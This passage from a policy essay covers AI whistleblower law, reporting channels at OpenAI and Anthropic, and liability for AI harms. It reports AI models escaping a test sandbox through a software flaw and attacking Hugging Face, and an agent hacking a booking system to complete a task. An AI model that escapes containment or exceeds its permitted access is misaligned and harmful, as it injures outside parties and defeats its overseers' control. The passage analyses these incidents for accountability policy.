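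Federal law already makes some retaliation a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but only if the whistleblower gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. A broader criminal ban might make executives more careful, but it would probably lead to few convictions. Prosecutors would have to prove a manager's motive beyond reasonable doubt, and managers usually have more than one possible motive. The proposed fine seems more useful, since the Labor Department could impose it without meeting that standard.

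### OpenAI's exit agreements

A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep certain information confidential. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise someone, usually the employer, and it can forbid statements that are true and already public. Companies ask staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join and sometimes ask them to sign both agreements when they leave.

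In 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement containing confidentiality and non-disparagement promises or lose their vested shares, which they had already earned as pay. LawAI explains that the non-disparagement promise would have barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even if they relied only on publicly known facts.

Sayidali and colleagues observe that the law offered little protection to Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future agreements. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo then signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

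Lawyers for some of the employees complained to the SEC that the agreements broke its rules. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman about them, his office later recalled. The episode helped build support for the federal bill. When Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced it, Coons's office (2025) said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged disclosures to the government.

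OpenAI's change was voluntary. American courts usually let adults sign away their rights unless a contract violates an important public policy, and judges don't always agree on which contracts do. A departing employee with a few weeks to decide and $2 million at stake can't easily wait for a court to rule on the agreement.

### Bars on silencing agreements

An agreement can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reports because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Even an employee who does know may not want to pay a lawyer to prove it.

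The federal bill would stop companies from using employment contracts or forced arbitration clauses to take away a whistleblower's rights, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains. Companies often require arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, because it keeps disputes out of public view. Gitau and colleagues object that this ban on waiving rights helps only after someone has reported. An employee still deciding whether to report would see the same frightening words in the contract as before.

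They want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of its agreement without showing that it silenced anyone. The agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would not directly help an engineer who wanted to tell a health agency that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

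SB 53 contains a similar prohibition for covered employees. LawAI warned that a draft of the bill banned only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports, and so might not apply to individual contracts. Legislators added contracts to the final version. A frontier developer therefore breaks the law by entering into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, even if it never tries to enforce it. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, which should help with the lack of awareness that the Government Accountability Office found.

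In this respect SB 53 is better than the federal bill, though its maximum fine of $10,000 is a far weaker deterrent than the SEC's penalties. SB 53 also would not clearly ban an agreement like OpenAI's. A developer could exempt reports to the attorney general and federal authorities, which SB 53 protects, and still try to stop a former employee from ever criticising it in public.

### Trade secrets

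A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An AI company's trade secrets could include its training methods, its models' weights and some unpublished test results. A person who wrongly discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or prosecution, whether or not they signed a contract.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials and lawyers, but only if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They must suspect a violation, even if it turns out that none occurred.

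This limit fits the purpose of the immunity, which is to stop companies from using trade secrets to hide evidence of offences. A company that obeys the law has a much stronger claim to keep its methods secret. But this reasoning fails for a model that is very dangerous yet legal to release.

Suppose a safety engineer finds that a model gives expert help with bioweapons. If the developer has published a false statement about the danger, it has violated SB 53, so the engineer can give the attorney general the test results in confidence and be immune from a federal trade secrets claim. If the developer has broken no law, SB 53 still forbids it from punishing the engineer for reporting a catastrophic risk, but the engineer would not clearly have that immunity.

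The immunity also applies only to claims under trade secret law. A company might instead sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement, so whistleblowers also need a ban on agreements that silence them. The Act encourages companies to tell staff about the immunity. A company that leaves it out of an employee's confidentiality agreement can't recover punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues that employee over a trade secret.

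### The case for confidentiality

The best argument for strict confidentiality is that developers have valuable secrets, thieves and foreign governments want to steal their models, some information about AI is dangerous to publish, and whistleblower protection would put such information in the wrong hands.

The claim about valuable secrets is true. LawAI notes that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of its employees, and developers would have less reason to pay for research. This justifies limits on what employees may disclose and to whom, but not non-disparagement agreements, which can forbid people to repeat information that is already public.

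Companies also face a real risk of theft. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October dismissals followed the arrest of one of its engineers, whom the authorities accused of bugging an executive meeting room. After such an incident, any company would look closely at staff who discussed its models in disappearing messages. But people also use disappearing messages to protect their privacy or avoid retaliation by a manager, so using them shows little by itself about anyone's purpose.

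Outsiders can also commit theft. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes lawmakers' concern about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another company's model outputs. Anyone who can use a model can collect its outputs, so a confidentiality agreement with staff offers little defence against distillation. None of the whistleblower laws discussed here protects an employee who gives model weights to a competitor or a foreign government.

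Some information is dangerous to publish, which is a stronger reason for secrecy than a company's profits. A report containing the exact prompts for getting pathogen instructions out of a model could help an attacker more than it helped the public. Even disclosing that a public model failed a safety test could help an attacker choose which model to try.

The premise that protection would expose secrets to the wrong people is the weakest, because a law can limit protection to reports that officials will keep confidential. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this by exempting covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a competitor can't get copies through a records request. Officials must also consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing a report to another part of government.

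No government office is perfectly secure, and Nolan reports that OpenAI's own agents have twice targeted the Australian government. But officials need far less information than a thief would. A report can explain that a model evaded its controls, and include the relevant logs, without containing the weights or the training code. Most of the argument about trade secrets and theft, and nearly all of the argument about dangerous information, therefore does not apply to confidential government channels.

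They don't help employees who need technical advice before they know whether they have anything to report. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff rely on outside experts to work out how to handle new risks, and a lawyer or an attorney general's office may not have that expertise. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This would work for a general question about what a type of test result means, but perhaps not for one that depends on the details of an unreleased model.

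Developers could solve more of the problem by approving outside organisations in advance and writing down what staff may share with them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out such rules. Written rules would also help the company in court, since it could show much more easily that it had dismissed someone for breaking a known rule and not for raising a concern.

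## Reporting channels inside AI companies

Most whistleblowers first report a problem to their own employer. Insiders had done so in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's commentary *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). At an AI company, reporting internally lets an employee discuss the details of an unreleased model without breaching a confidentiality agreement, and the people who hear the report can fix the problem.

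But with an internal report, the company also learns that someone is complaining. AIWI adds that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involved people who first reported internally. A badly designed channel can therefore expose the people it is supposed to help. The 95% figure doesn't prove that internal channels are unusually dangerous, because most whistleblowers use them anyway and an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential letter to the SEC that it never hears about.

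### What a working channel needs

Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous, confidential channel that the board governs, independently of the company's executives and lawyers. They also want monthly updates for the person who reported, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and ideally a way to report to the board directly.

Investigators usually have questions about a report, so an anonymous reporting channel must let them write to a person they can't identify. The content of a report can also reveal its author. If only four people saw the log of a failed test, any manager who reads a report about the log can guess who wrote it. The company therefore also has to limit who sees reports, and it needs a ban on retaliation that still protects reporters after they are identified.

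Safety reports are harder to investigate independently than most others. Human resources can investigate a team leader accused of harassment because the team leader has no power over human resources. But a report that a model is too dangerous to release may challenge a decision approved by the chief executive, to whom nearly everyone in the company answers. Company lawyers have a different conflict, because their job includes limiting the company's liability, and a written warning can increase it. The board is better placed, but its members may be unable to interpret test results without relying on technical staff who work for the executives. An outside expert with access to the model could help the board interpret them.

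Staff who report a problem need to hear back, because otherwise they can't tell whether the company fixed it or ignored it. Some will give up, and others will go to a regulator about a problem the company has already fixed. Since any internal channel can fail, staff also need to be free to contact officials without asking the company first or waiting for it to finish its review.

### What the law requires

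SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Covered employees can use it to report, in good faith, a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use it too, but only to report violations of law. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share the reports and its responses with the board every quarter.

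The monthly update is the most useful of these rules for an employee, who can go to the attorney general if the updates show no progress. The quarterly report makes it hard for executives to keep a series of warnings from the directors, but a company could receive a warning just after one report and release the model before the next. SB 53 also lets the company choose the investigator, who could be the executive responsible for the release.

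LawAI identifies another gap in SB 53, which makes companies report critical safety incidents but doesn't specifically protect people who warn that one might happen, even if they use internal channels. For example, a security engineer might warn a manager that a model's weights would be easy to steal. A theft that caused property loss would be a critical safety incident, but before one happens, SB 53 protects the warning only if it also concerns a catastrophic risk or a violation of law.

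In Europe, Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice covers risk culture at companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It includes a promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities, and yearly notice to staff of the whistleblowing policy. Yearly notice addresses a problem that SB 53's monthly updates can't, since employees won't use a channel they have never heard of. However, sending a yearly email doesn't prove that employees know about the policy.

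### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, covers employees, interns, agents, contract staff and anyone else who provides services to the company. It covers former employees and job applicants only where EU whistleblower law requires it. People can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it can't see metadata that would identify people who report anonymously, and it can send them questions through the same system.

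OpenAI handles a report according to its subject. If the report concerns misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a breach of the law, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. In serious cases the company may notify the board's audit committee.

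OpenAI has a different procedure for "AI safety concerns", which include insufficient safeguards, gaps in testing and new risks from a model's capabilities. The compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can close the matter if they are, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation", and promises to tell the person who raised the concern when it is over.

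Treating the two kinds of report differently makes sense because an investigator can establish whether someone falsified a test, but not whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster is acceptable. Competent people will disagree about the second question. But the review mainly examines how the company made its decision. If the authorised executives knew all the facts and chose to release a dangerous model anyway, compliance staff could conclude that the process had worked.

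The boundary between the two procedures is also unclear. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as an AI safety concern. But breaking its published framework can also violate SB 53, and violations of law count as misconduct. An employee who reports such a breach as a possible violation of law therefore has a much stronger claim to a formal investigation.

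Two other parts of the policy don't fully match SB 53. OpenAI defines good faith as a "reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, whereas SB 53 opens the internal channel to anyone covered who honestly believes there is a danger. The policy also doesn't promise the monthly updates on safety concerns or the quarterly reports to the board that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both anyway, but employees wouldn't learn about these requirements from the policy.

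The policy is clearer about what staff can do if the internal channel fails. They can go to outside authorities at any time without notifying OpenAI, and the policy lists the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues". *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the nonprofit AIWI, calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders, so it was partly judging their response to its own advice.

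### Anthropic's narrower channel

Anthropic first published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that other policies, which were not public at the time, covered other concerns. AIWI thought the channel was probably open to research partners and organisations that evaluate models, as well as to employees, but wanted Anthropic to confirm this.

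At Anthropic, the main recipient of reports is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions about developing and releasing models and so could receive a complaint about their own decision. Under the December policy, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, improves on this. Staff can choose to send reports to at least one executive whom the officer does not manage, and the recipients of any report about the officer's conduct include a board member.

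Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and to update the board each quarter on reports, substantiated or not. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. It also shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, which makes the channel more useful because they can compare what the company tells the public with what it knows.

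| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Staff and anyone who provides services to the company | Staff, and probably research partners |
| Subject | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who handles a safety report | Compliance team, with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive |
| Route to the board | If the compliance team considers it appropriate | Every quarter, and promptly for confirmed, material risks |
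| Public figures on use | No commitment | No commitment |

Anthropic's board will probably hear more about safety reports than OpenAI's policy guarantees its own board will, but OpenAI's staff can raise far more subjects. The difference in subjects matters more if Anthropic relaxes its rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises version 3.0 of the rules for weakening the company's commitment to pause development. If the rules no longer require a pause, continuing development does not breach them, and an employee who thinks it reckless has no breach to report through Anthropic's channel. Anthropic also runs an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but neither is an obvious place to accuse an executive of recklessness.

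### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In December 2025 AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. That month Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress (Fortune, 2025). The two views are compatible, since a company can describe its policy to an assessor without publishing all of it.

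xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a poor reason for secrecy. Someone deciding whether to take a job at xAI has an interest in the policy, and so does a member of the public who depends on xAI's staff to speak up.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) also scored the content of the policies on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows some of these scores, published in November 2025, alongside the governance and accountability grades from the institute's July 2026 index.

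| Company | Policy quality overall | Range of people protected | Ease of access to the policy | Information on outside reporting | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 | C- |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 | C |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 | B |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | F |

The best policy scored less than half marks overall. The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. The November scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic published its policy a month later and OpenAI revised its own in January.

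### What the ratings measure

For the July index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and the company's culture and record. The governance grade is the closest thing to a whistleblowing grade in the index's summary, though it also reflects the fourth indicator and the reviewers chose their own weights.

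Meta's result shows why the third indicator is needed. The Future of Life Institute found the quality of Meta's policy "reasonable" but considered that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A Meta employee who reads the policy and then sees the company pursue a former colleague for speaking will probably pay more attention to how the colleague was treated than to the policy.

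The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its F may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Meta, the only American company that had refused to answer as of December 2025, responded in 2026. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks in which twelve companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It gives each company a percentage score on each of 65 criteria drawn from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

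The governance results bear most directly on internal reports. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. In a bank, a worried employee could take a problem to a risk officer or an auditor whose job is to challenge the people making money. Most AI developers have not committed to such roles in their frameworks, so the independence of an investigation depends on the goodwill of executives. A company that matched the best governance commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so the difficulty of the task alone can't explain the low scores.

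Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments exist on paper, and they acknowledge that companies may not follow them. A company may also have an audit department that its safety framework doesn't mention.

### Whether staff use the channels

AIWI treats publishing a policy as only the first level of openness, and publishing data on how the system performs as the second. This data includes the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. As of December 2025, no AI company had reached the second level, and the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies don't commit either company to reaching it.

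The only public result from these channels appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR was examining Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work in ways that led to catastrophe, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about that argument. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

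That answer is hard to interpret. There may have been no breaches, or staff may have raised problems in ordinary meetings. They may also have been unaware of the channel or afraid to use it. The research on hotlines at listed American companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer lawsuits, which suggests that outsiders shouldn't take a low number of reports as a good sign. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents in general, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

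Some of AIWI's measures are ambiguous too. A high share of anonymous reports could mean that staff trust the technology or that they are afraid to give their names. A company could learn more from an anonymous survey, run by outsiders, that asks staff whether they know how to report a dangerous model and what they think would happen to them if they did. Retaliation short of dismissal is also hard to count. OpenAI includes gradual isolation in its definition of retaliation, and it may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to check for retaliation. But this check is part of the misconduct procedure, and OpenAI lists it for cases such as harassment and discrimination, so someone who had raised a concern about a model would have to notice the retaliation and report it themselves.

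In the most serious public allegation about internal warnings in 2026, House Democrats said that two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face hack. If that is right, the employees knew whom to tell and were willing to do so, and the failure was in how the executives responded. A better hotline would not have helped much, but a rule requiring such warnings to go to the board within days might have.

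The October dismissals will also affect whether other staff come forward. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three, colleagues can't see the evidence and have to judge from the outcome. OpenAI could give them better evidence by publishing how many people raised safety concerns each year, how many of those concerns changed a decision, and how many of those people still worked there a year later.

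## Who the designer is, and what holding them accountable means

Reporting channels can bring a danger to light, but somebody still has to answer for the harm if managers ignore a warning or nobody gives one. Many AI principles want "designers" to be "accountable", and both words are vague. Accountability can mean any of four things:

- **Moral responsibility** is deserving blame for what happened.
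- **Accountability** in the strict sense is having to explain a decision to people entitled to ask about it, and to face their judgement.
- **Civil liability** is having to pay the victims.
- **A public penalty** is a fine or criminal punishment for breaking the law.

The Hugging Face hack shows how easily these can diverge. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had also put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself stopped the attack, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

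If somebody at OpenAI carelessly approved the test without checking the sandbox, that person deserved blame as soon as the attack began, whatever courts and regulators did later. OpenAI then partly accounted for its conduct, without paying anyone or admitting an offence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company meanwhile answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

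TechSpot reported in July that Hugging Face, the main victim, was not suing OpenAI, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes its demand for $100 million instead. If OpenAI had paid, Hugging Face would have been compensated without any court finding OpenAI liable. Civil liability can also exist without blame. Under a strict liability rule (the subject of the next section), OpenAI would have had to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Lawsuits can also end without a public explanation, because companies often settle them on confidential terms.

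*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had brought criminal charges by 13 October. California sued on 16 November, seeking civil penalties partly because OpenAI had allegedly misled people about its safeguards. A court could punish such deception even if the models had never escaped. A principle that requires only "accountability" is weak because a company could claim to have met it by publishing a blog post.

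### Who the designer is

OpenAI trained the models in the Hugging Face case, ran them and gave them their task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. But OpenAI is more than one legal entity. California sued OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100", placeholders that let the state add other people or companies later. It named no executive. Florida had sued in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida named five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

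Most cases will involve more parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user's instruction was harmless. Whoever built the agent chose what it could access and which safeguards to add, and the developer trained a model that would hack a booking system to complete a task. A cloud company may have hosted the agent.

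Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This seems right for the fitness class. The developer could have tested for that behaviour before release, while a small business that bought access to the model probably could not. The business would deserve more of the responsibility if it had ignored the developer's warnings or given the agent an administrator's password.

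Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a business downloads one, removes its safeguards and builds an agent that attacks a bank, the model's developer can argue that it no longer controlled the model. But it gave up that control voluntarily, and it could easily have foreseen that somebody would remove the safeguards.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI with nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise keep clear responsibility for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. The comparison works best for stolen weights. It fits open-weight models less well because their developers intend people to take them, while nuclear operators never offer their fuel to the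 public. Some people also use open-weight models for protection. Hugging Face investigated the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because commercial AI tools refused to process the attacker's code. Making every open-weight developer pay for every misuse would put such benefits at risk (the next section considers strict liability for these releases).

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, worries about AI agents with no owner. An agent might keep running on a rented server after its user had died or lost control of it. Whoever trained the model and whoever rents out the server might still be liable, but it would be difficult to find them and show what they did wrong.

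### Many hands and the responsibility gap

When many people in a company contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. In a case like the Hugging Face hack, one team might switch off the filters, another maintain the software service and a third watch the logs. Each could reasonably believe that the others' precautions were enough. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues quoted press reports that the company's evaluations ran so fast and produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

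The problem is serious for anyone who wants to blame an individual, but much less so for a victim who wants compensation. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, so a victim can sue the company without finding out which engineer made the mistake. Senior managers are to blame if nobody had the job of checking the whole system.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), about machines that learn:

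1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers of a learning machine can't do this, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned and not only on rules they wrote.
3. Its users can't do it either.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.

So nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause. Matthias thought society had to either accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

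The usual reply is that makers can foresee the kind of harm a machine might do even if they can't predict the particular act. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bengio and colleagues use the same reasoning in their standard of liability.

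If harm is described broadly enough, this reply makes every harm foreseeable, because everyone has heard that AI might do something terrible. A fairer test is whether the developer could foresee this type of harm and a precaution against it. OpenAI could easily have foreseen both. It was testing models' ability to hack, with the filters off, so an attack on an outsider was the obvious danger and a secure sandbox the obvious precaution. Matthias's argument would be much stronger if a model trained to translate recipes broke into a bank without any earlier sign of such behaviour.

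Another reply is that people can control whether to run a machine they don't understand. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is to blame for taking the risk, although they didn't choose whom it would bite. This answers most of Matthias's argument, but it blames the person for the risk they took rather than the harm that followed. If blame should match recklessness alone, a laboratory that ran the same reckless test as OpenAI and got lucky would deserve just as much blame, however different the damage. Many people find that hard to accept, and the part of the responsibility gap that remains probably concerns blame for the damage itself.

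A gap in moral responsibility needn't leave victims unpaid, because the law can require payment without blame. The gap matters more in criminal law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to attack another company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably be a crime if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately. Mills reports that senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Act to "AI agent operators".

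### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one defence in civil cases. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers a hospital that uses a diagnostic model and a start-up that modifies an open-weight one, as well as the original developer.

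Legislators acted without knowing of any defendant who had escaped liability by blaming an AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no such case, but cited a Canadian attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a discount after the flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

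TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about what an AI system did. Senators amended it in September 2025, and the final law explicitly leaves defendants free to present evidence on three matters:

- causation, for example that the victim would have suffered the harm anyway;
- foreseeability, for example that no reasonable developer could have expected it;
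- the comparative fault of others, such as a deployer who removed the safeguards.

Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Suppose the customer who lost a place in the fitness class sued the developer in California. The developer couldn't argue that the agent had decided on its own to hack, but it could argue that nothing in its tests had suggested such behaviour, or that the company that built the agent had been careless.

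Defendants can therefore still use much of Matthias's argument as evidence. They may not say "the AI did it, so we are not responsible", but they may say "nobody could have predicted this". The distinction matters because a defendant claiming autonomy would have asked the court to treat the AI as a separate wrongdoer and look no further. A claim of unforeseeability leads to questions about what the developer tested and what its staff knew, and people protected by whistleblower laws may provide the answers. AB 316 doesn't settle everything, however. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic was still warning in September 2026 that liability for autonomous AI was an open legal question.

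### Fines

The new AI safety laws rely mainly on fines. The New York maximums below are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| Law | What it punishes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Failing to publish required documents, report an incident or follow the company's own framework; false statements about risk | $1 million per violation |
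| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Failing to make required reports; false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices | $2,500 per violation |

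For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, one SB 53 fine would be at most $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, 300 times as much. Only the EU's fine is likely to change whether the developer releases a profitable model, although a company that broke SB 53 many times could owe more than one fine.

Such fines punish a breach of duty, whether or not anyone got hurt. Kodama and Chen explain that a large developer can owe a penalty under SB 53 for failing to follow its own framework. If it follows the framework, reports honestly and its model still contributes to 60 deaths, it owes nothing under that provision. Another developer could owe a fine for waiting until day 16 to report that a model had deceived its staff, even if nobody was injured. SB 53 does not compensate victims, who have to bring their own claims.

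California's suit against OpenAI goes somewhat further. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to restore money that people lost and make the company give up profits from practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At $2,500 each, 80 violations would cost $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion.

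### Criminal penalties for executives

The Future of Life Institute's declaration calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The main argument is that fines are paid by shareholders rather than by the executive who chose the release date, who may even keep a bonus for meeting it. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or an insurer. A fine also can't deter a company from taking a risk that would bankrupt it anyway if things went wrong.

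American law has precedents for holding executives personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had failed to. He was fined $250, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows up to 20 years in prison for executives who wilfully certify false accounts.

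Critics can reply that a catastrophe may follow from a reasonable decision. Suppose ten chief executives each release a model with a 1% chance of disaster, and one of the models causes a disaster. Punishing only the executive who released that model would be punishing bad luck. A jury that knows people died may also struggle to believe that the risk looked small beforehand. If 1% was an unacceptable risk, all ten executives deserved punishment, and prosecutors could have acted before anyone died.

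Personal liability could also make executives less willing to hear bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. Liability already gives companies a motive to discourage written warnings, and the threat of prison would give executives a personal one. A law can weaken that motive by punishing deliberate ignorance as well as knowledge.

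The case for prison is strongest when executives lie to regulators, hide test results or destroy warnings. They know when they are doing these things, so punishing them doesn't depend on luck or on predicting what a model will do. The case is much weaker when they make a risky decision openly and on good evidence.

Current proposals mostly stop short of this. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, widened an investigation of OpenAI to include possible criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), but the case against Altman personally is civil. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that Uthmeier has also proposed criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes. A corporation can't go to prison, so its punishment would in practice be a larger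 fine and a criminal record.

### Engineers who took part

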